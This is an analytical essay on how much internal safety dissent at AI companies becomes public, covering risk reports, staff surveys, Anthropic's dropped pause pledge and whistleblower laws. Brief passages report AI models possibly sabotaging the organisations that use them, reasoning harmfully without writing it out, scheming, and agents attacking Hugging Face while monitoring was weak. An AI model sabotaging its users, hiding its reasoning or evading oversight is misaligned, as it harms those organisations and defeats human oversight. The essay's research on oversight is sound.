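The overall scores, 34% for Anthropic and 33% for OpenAI, are no guide to dissent, because speak-up culture counts for less than 1% of each. It makes up a third of the marks for risk culture, which is a tenth of the marks for governance, which is a quarter of the total. None of these figures is enough to establish whether OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 were retaliation.

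### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest thing to published internal disagreement at any of the six companies is a set of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The first report, a pilot in 2025, assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the organisations that use it. Anthropic (2025) gave the unredacted text to METR and to its own Stress-Testing Team, and asked both to review the report and its redactions. It later published a review from each.

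METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of harmful reasoning "instinctively", without writing it out, and that the report's tests might not reveal this. METR thought this unlikely.

Anthropic edited its draft in response to the two reviews before publishing it. This is good practice, but if a reviewer objects to a paragraph and the company rewrites it, the objection may disappear from both documents. Readers see only the disagreements that remain after editing and can't tell how many there were originally.

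In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the danger from models that automate research and development as "very low". That May, METR published two versions of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the original text and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. An appendix explains the differences. A historian can compare the versions to see which criticisms the company was ready to act on. Even allowing for the changes, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

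METR's criticism is serious, but METR is an outside organisation, so this isn't internal safety dissent. The Stress-Testing Team's review comes closer because the team's members are employees. But they were reviewing a risk analysis, and an employee can find fault with an analysis without opposing the model's release.

Anthropic's current policy also treats the two kinds of reviewer differently. Outside reviewers must publish their findings, and they can write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they leave out confidential details. This improves on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, none of which promised not to interfere with outside findings. But Anthropic requires an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models that could largely automate AI research and omits information readers need to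 judge the risk. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

Employees' comments have no such route to the public. In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed who must receive the unredacted report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. That minimum is less than 4% of the 5,300 employees it had two months later. The other staff with regular clearance still get a minimally redacted version, but fewer people can now tell whether the omissions matter.

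The August report did disclose a mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic had overlooked the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers, and it raised one of its February risk ratings from very low to low. The correction is good evidence that the company changed its assessment, but it doesn't show whether anyone had mentioned those platforms in February and been ignored.

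Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has invited such criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review, also by outsiders, of the company's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also surveyed its employees on a question that could have obliged it to add safeguards, and it reported the results in its system cards. The question was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was a danger threshold under the company's 2025 policy. Anthropic surveyed staff because its standard tests had become too easy to settle the matter.

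| System card | Staff surveyed | Question | Answers | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | Could the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software? | None thought so in the final count | Anthropic contacted staff whose first answers had pointed the other way, and they revised or clarified them |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 18 | Can it do so already, or could it within three months? | One thought it already could; four gave it a 50% chance within three months | None, although Anthropic expected that one would have lowered the numbers |

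The 16 unanimous answers in the first result are too few to show that all staff agreed. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random, and 17% of all staff would have said "yes", there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of the 16 did. METR asked for improvements to the surveys' sample size, framing and answer options.

The follow-up is a bigger problem than the sample, because correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the result. Suppose four of 16 people answer "yes" and 12 answer "no", and a quarter of each group misread the question. If the company contacts only the "yes" group, the "yes" count falls from four to three. If it contacts everybody, three people also switch from "no" to "yes", and the count rises to six. There are still good reasons to ask people what they meant, and respondents may well have had an easier task in mind than the one Anthropic was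 asking about.

The staff in the first group also learn that their answer has attracted attention. An engineer who gets a message about her response shortly before a launch may reconsider it on the merits, or she may decide the point isn't worth an argument. As with the Supreme Court justices who changed their votes, readers can't tell from the final count who was persuaded and who gave in. Publishing the first answers beside the final ones would at least show how many people changed their answers.

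Averages can hide disagreement too. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported a fourfold mean increase in staff productivity from using Mythos Preview. That mean could result from everyone reporting about a fourfold increase, or from half the staff reporting no increase and the other half a sevenfold one.

The consequences of a "yes" about one junior researcher also changed between the two surveys, because the policy that took effect in February 2026 raised the threshold. In its current form, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or if it doubles the pace of AI progress. Staff may therefore feel freer to answer "yes". The rise from none to one could reflect a better model, a less awkward question or the missing follow-up.

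### An incident report as a source

OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Such reports reconstruct what the systems did and how the company responded. For a study of dissent, the important period is before the attack, when somebody might have warned that the testing arrangements were unsafe.

OpenAI's own report may cover the technical events but leave out a warning that two employees reportedly gave executives about poor monitoring during testing. The members of Congress who raised the warning in October cited the New York Times, and they would have had a reason to quote OpenAI's report instead if it had described the warning. The omission is only an inference from how they argued.

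If a technical report didn't mention the warning, that would be only weak evidence against the employees' claim. Such a report isn't meant to list everyone who raised a concern, so it fails one of Lange's conditions for an argument from silence. Its writers may also never have seen the warning if it went to executives. A statement that investigators had searched for earlier warnings and found none would be much stronger evidence, because it would commit the company to a claim that a court could test.

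### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can explain a decision in detail without revealing who opposed it, as Anthropic did when it removed its best-known safety promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

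The old promise already had an exception. As Stelling and colleagues note, it allowed Anthropic to consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The new policy made competitors' behaviour central. Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
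- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor is close behind and careless, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic's reason is that a developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

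This argument complicates the search for dissent because people on both sides could object on grounds of risk. An employee who wanted to keep the pledge might have feared that Anthropic would release a dangerous model under pressure. Another who had wanted to drop it years earlier might have feared that a unilateral pause would let a worse developer take the lead. Each would count as a safety dissenter at the time the company decided against them.

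| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge | The texts of the two versions | Documented |
| The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed the change, and the board approved it | The policy's rules for making changes | Inferred |
| Some employees had told outsiders that the pledge was binding | One person's recollection | Alleged |
| Some employees opposed the change | The published policy and its change log don't mention any | Unknown |

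The second claim is only inferred because the policy sets out who must approve a change but does not record the approval. It requires the board to consult the Trust but does not include a vote count or describe the Trust's advice. The published text could have been the same even if a director had voted against the change or a trustee had warned against it.

The evidence for the third claim comes from an online discussion of Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In that post, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explained the change and asked readers to take his account of the original goals as his own. One commenter recalled that in almost every conversation, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. The commenter made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements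 had seemed clear and consistent.

People who had vouched for a promise had some reason to object when the company withdrew it, but they might equally have been persuaded by the new argument. The commenter's recollection is therefore better evidence of what staff believed before the decision than of how they reacted to it. Outside critics were unhappy, and thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. But outsiders' anger isn't evidence of a dispute inside the company.

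The policy's change log contains a few hints of later disagreement. In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even where its new promises didn't require it to, and called this mostly a clarification. Later that month it let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it revised the threshold for automated research because of issues that had "come up in discussion".

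Somebody evidently raised those issues, but the change log doesn't identify who it was or show whether that person was inside the company. The Trust may have demanded its new powers because it disliked losing the pledge, or Anthropic may have planned to grant them all along. The log would probably look the same either way, so it can't help us choose between these explanations.

The absence of named opponents is weak evidence that staff agreed. Silence from Anthropic's staff is somewhat more informative than silence from OpenAI's staff was before May 2024, because Anthropic limits its use of non-disparagement clauses. But an objection made in a meeting or in a comment on a draft would normally stay private.

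The missing documents include the comments on drafts of version 3.0, the board's minutes and whatever the Trust wrote in reply. Any one of them could change the status of the fourth claim in the table from "unknown".

### Why visible dissent can't rank companies

It is tempting to conclude that the company with the most public disagreement has the most unhappy staff, or that the company with the least has the most to hide. Neither follows, because the amount of dissent that outsiders see depends on two things:

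visible objections = actual objections × disclosure rate

Suppose staff at an open company make 50 objections in a year and 40% of them become public, while staff at a secretive company make 200 and 5% become public. Outsiders will count 20 objections at the open company and 10 at the secretive one. The open company will look twice as divided even though it had a quarter as many objections.

Rough estimates of how open the companies are may not be enough to correct the ranking. Suppose a researcher estimates that the open company discloses 20% to 50% of objections and the secretive company 2% to 20%. The open company's 20 visible objections then imply a total of 40 to 100, and the secretive company's ten imply a total of 50 to 500. These ranges overlap, so either company could have had more objections.

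AI developers differ in how open they are about disagreement, and also in how much lawsuits and former employees have revealed. Much of what outsiders know about disagreement at OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit, former employees and a public quarrel over dismissals. The messages about Meta's chatbots surfaced because New Mexico sued the company. Anthropic itself published surveys of its staff and METR's criticisms. When nobody has sued a company and its former employees keep quiet, outsiders might have no comparable evidence even if its staff argued just as much.

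The number of objections also depends on a company's size and on when it asks for opinions. A company with ten times as many employees will usually have more people who object to something. If managers consult the safety team early and change their plans, the team may have nothing left to object to by the release. A safety team at another company might be equally silent because it has given up.

Developers have no common unit for disagreement, and they don't report even simpler facts in comparable ways. Pistillo and colleagues found that each company uses its own measures of how far AI agents have taken over its research. Anthropic gives the share of research work that its model "leads", which was 26% in August 2026, whereas OpenAI gives the number of agent workdays for each human workday, which was 5.7. Both figures concern the same trend, but neither can be converted into the other.

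Ranking companies by visible dissent could also lead them to disclose less of it. Stelling and colleagues expect public assessments to influence companies through their reputations, and they warn that firms may make strong written commitments mainly for show. If journalists counted every published objection against the company, executives would have a reason to stop publishing reviews like METR's, while companies that had never published any would face no such penalty.

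To compare two companies fairly, researchers would start with similar decisions, such as the release of each company's most capable model, and ask people in the same roles the same questions. They would need to know how many people each company consulted, how many advised against the release and what happened to their advice. Judging by Anthropic's policy and the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, none of the six frameworks commits its company to publishing those numbers.

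## Which rules would leave a fuller record?

Companies promise little in their policies about publishing dissent, so a fuller record would probably have to come from law or outside pressure. A rule can protect the person who objects, make the company keep what she wrote, or make the company publish it.

In the earlier invented example, one private objection in ten reached the public. If legal protection persuaded nine of the ten people to speak instead of six, and nothing else changed, an average of 1.5 objections would become public. A rule that made the company keep every written objection would also raise the average to 1.5, and a rule that made it publish everything it kept would raise it to two. All three rules together would raise it to 4.5. Most of the objections still missing would be ones that nobody wrote down.

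### What the four laws cover

The US state laws mostly require companies to publish documents, while the EU's whistleblower rules and a bill in the US Congress mostly protect people who speak up. None of them requires a company to publish internal objections.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Who is protected | For which concerns | Reported to whom | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law | The state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's boss, or certain colleagues with power to investigate | Contractors; reports to journalists |
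| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Nobody specifically | None | Anyone can report an incident to a state office | The final law has no section on employees |
| EU AI Act with the Whistleblower Directive, combined since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act, or acts that defeat its purpose | The company or an authority; the public in some cases | Most risks that break no rule; military and national security uses |
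| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security failures, breaches of federal law and poor responses to specific dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's boss | Reports to journalists |

Before California passed SB 53, its governor commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public information as key ways to increase transparency. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers and makes companies publish information, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

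The law archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they must publish a justification within 30 days. They must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A developer can meet all of these requirements without mentioning that anyone disagreed.

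Because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, a covered employee who reports a breach has legal protection. An employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

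Many safety objections concern harms that fall short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, a chatbot's harm to children would rarely meet SB 53's definition.

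SB 53 also protects warnings only to certain recipients. METR is neither a public authority nor an employee's manager, so the law doesn't protect an employee simply for telling METR about a danger. It would be little help to OpenAI's three dismissed researchers if they were dismissed only for their contacts with METR. It might help if they could show that a warning to their managers about a catastrophic risk had contributed to the dismissals.

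An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. Such a lawsuit could leave a valuable record, because the company would have a reason to produce evidence of its motives and the employee's lawyers could request the managers' messages.

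Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company has to update the person who made the report every month and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. This makes a warning more likely to reach the board. But SB 53 doesn't set how long companies must keep the reports. Its five-year retention rule covers only information that a company redacts from documents it has to publish, so it doesn't cover an objection that was never in such a document.

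Outsiders won't see the individual reports that reach the state either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about these individual reports. That could give outsiders a first count of formal warnings, though it probably won't show which decisions the warnings concerned.

Some of these gaps came from amendments made while legislators were negotiating the bill. One amendment removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a California Legislature analysis. Another made companies' assessments of internally used models confidential. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the safety teams who report illegal conduct.

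New York went further in the same direction. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and company officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended version she signed in March 2026 removed all of these protections. It also dropped the requirements for a yearly independent audit and for the company to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

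New York's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same five-year rule for redacted information and the same gap as California's law.

The EU's directive is broader. It allows a worker to go to the press if she has reported a breach and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Companies with at least 50 workers must set up a reporting channel and keep a record of every report, although for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. Of the four laws, the directive comes closest to requiring companies to keep records of objections. Each member state applies it through its own law, so it is uncertain how much the directive would help an engineer working for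 an American company in California.

The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people rather than documents, by prohibiting retaliation against those who report security vulnerabilities or violations. Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*, says that a worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay. Violations would include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger, even if the danger is not already illegal. Sayidali and colleagues consider that provision essential, but still want Congress to widen the current proposals.

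Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the head of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reported in November that Grassley had tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

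Another bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to its co-author's office, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December, the co-author was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). It is unclear how either version would affect California's protections for employees.

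### Channels that create a file

Unlike legal protection, a formal dissent channel makes people write their objections down. Several US government agencies have one. Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that mainly inform leaders about a disagreement from those that try to resolve it.

The State Department's Dissent Channel, which dates from 1971, mainly informs senior officials of disagreement over foreign policy. Diplomats send a message disputing a policy, and the policy planning staff distribute it and reply. In most years, diplomats send only a handful of messages, but in 2017 about 1,000 people signed one against President Trump's ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries.

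The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, has a procedure for resolving technical disputes, called the Differing Professional Opinions process. It works roughly as follows:

1. An employee first discusses her concern with her managers. If that doesn't settle it, she submits a written opinion that identifies the decision she disputes and gives her reasons.
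2. A senior manager appoints a three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside her chain of command. She can suggest candidates for one of the places.
3. The panel hears from her and writes a report with its recommendations. If she wants to stay anonymous, a surrogate can represent her.
4. The senior manager makes a decision and explains it in writing.
5. She can appeal to a higher official. When the case is over, she can ask the NRC to publish the file.

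Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process in July 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults nearby. The panel disagreed. The NRC rejected his appeal in September 2014 and released the file. Anyone can now read who objected, on what grounds and how the agency answered. Outsiders know less than this about almost every release by an AI developer.

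Peck's case took 14 months. An AI company could release and replace a model in that time, so a similar process would leave a good record of an objection but might not delay the release. A developer that wanted the objection to affect the decision would need a panel that could report within days.

Dissent channels also fail to record objections from people who are afraid to use them. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that fear of retaliation has often deterred employees, and that retaliation has occasionally happened even though most agencies forbid it. In 1971 Archer Blood, the US consul general in Dhaka, forwarded his staff's protest against American silence over killings by the Pakistani army, and the Nixon administration soon removed him from his post. In 2017 the White House press secretary said that diplomats who objected to the travel ban should "either get with the program or they can go".

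These cases don't show how common retaliation is, and people may send few messages because they are afraid or because they are content. Legal protection for people who use dissent channels is also uncertain. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the federal office that protects whistleblowers has said that statutory protection for using these channels is "untested". A company's channel would raise the same question, because an objection to a lawful release might fall outside every law in the table.

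### Outside assessors and investors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies. An assessor could find objections that never entered a formal channel, but only with the right access. As of November, OpenAI's assessors couldn't read the company's internal chat, which probably contains many objections.

At AI developers, including Anthropic, an assessor who can see test results and safeguards can judge whether a release is safe. To find out who opposed it, she would also need to see the recommendations sent to executives and the comments on drafts, and to talk privately with staff. She would also need permission to report what she found.

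Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing adds disclosure duties, but few that concern dissent. A company selling shares to the public must describe the material risks to investors. Once its shares are registered, Item 5.02 of Form 8-K can require it to disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement. US law also protects employees of these companies who report suspected securities fraud, which could include misleading investors about a model's safety. The company wouldn't normally have to disclose an engineer's objection to a release in its filings.

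Listed companies must also let employees anonymously report accounting concerns to a committee of the board. Securities law has no equivalent requirement for concerns about AI safety, although California's SB 53 now requires something similar.

### Would people still speak?

The main argument against publishing dissent is that people would speak less freely. In the invented example, six people speak and the company keeps two written objections. If a law made the company publish every written objection it kept, but this halved the number of people who spoke, three would speak and the company would keep and publish one objection on average. Outsiders would learn no more than before, and managers would hear half as many warnings.

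The Federal Reserve's experience suggests that this danger remains even if publication is delayed, which is one of the usual remedies. Its officials expected a five-year delay but spoke differently anyway, perhaps because many of them expected to still be working in the same field by then.

A longer delay would offer more protection. US agencies cannot withhold documents that are at least 25 years old solely because they record internal deliberations, and historians have used freedom of information law to obtain dissent messages from the 1970s. But a 25-year delay would suit a historical archive better than a safety law, because the records would come too late to be of use to anyone regulating the companies today.

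Under a sealed deposit rule, the company would give its file on each major release to an independent archive, which would open it after a long, fixed period, or sooner if there were a serious accident. The company could also publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, on the day of the release. If someone later altered the file, the code would no longer match. But a hash can't show whether the company left an objection out of the original file.

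Courts may order a sealed archive to be opened. Boston College interviewed former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland on the understanding that the recordings would stay closed until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government, acting for the British authorities, demanded some of the tapes for a murder investigation, and the courts made the college hand over part of the collection. An archive for AI developers would need legal protection, but judges and legislators would be reluctant to let it withhold evidence of serious harm.

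The remaining option is to publish the objection without the objector's name. The State Department accepted a version of this in 2023. Twenty-three embassy staff had sent a message warning of Kabul's collapse a month before the city fell in 2021. The department first refused to give the message to a committee of the House of Representatives, arguing that this would discourage future dissent, but eventually let members read it with the signatories' names hidden.

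Removing names protects objectors less well in a small team, and does little to protect them from managers who heard the advice in person. Combining several decisions in one report protects them more. If a company consulted eight people on each of five releases, it could report that six of the 40 recommendations were against release, and give the main grounds and the company's replies. Readers couldn't match an objection to a person or, in most cases, to a particular model, but they would know how many people the company had asked.
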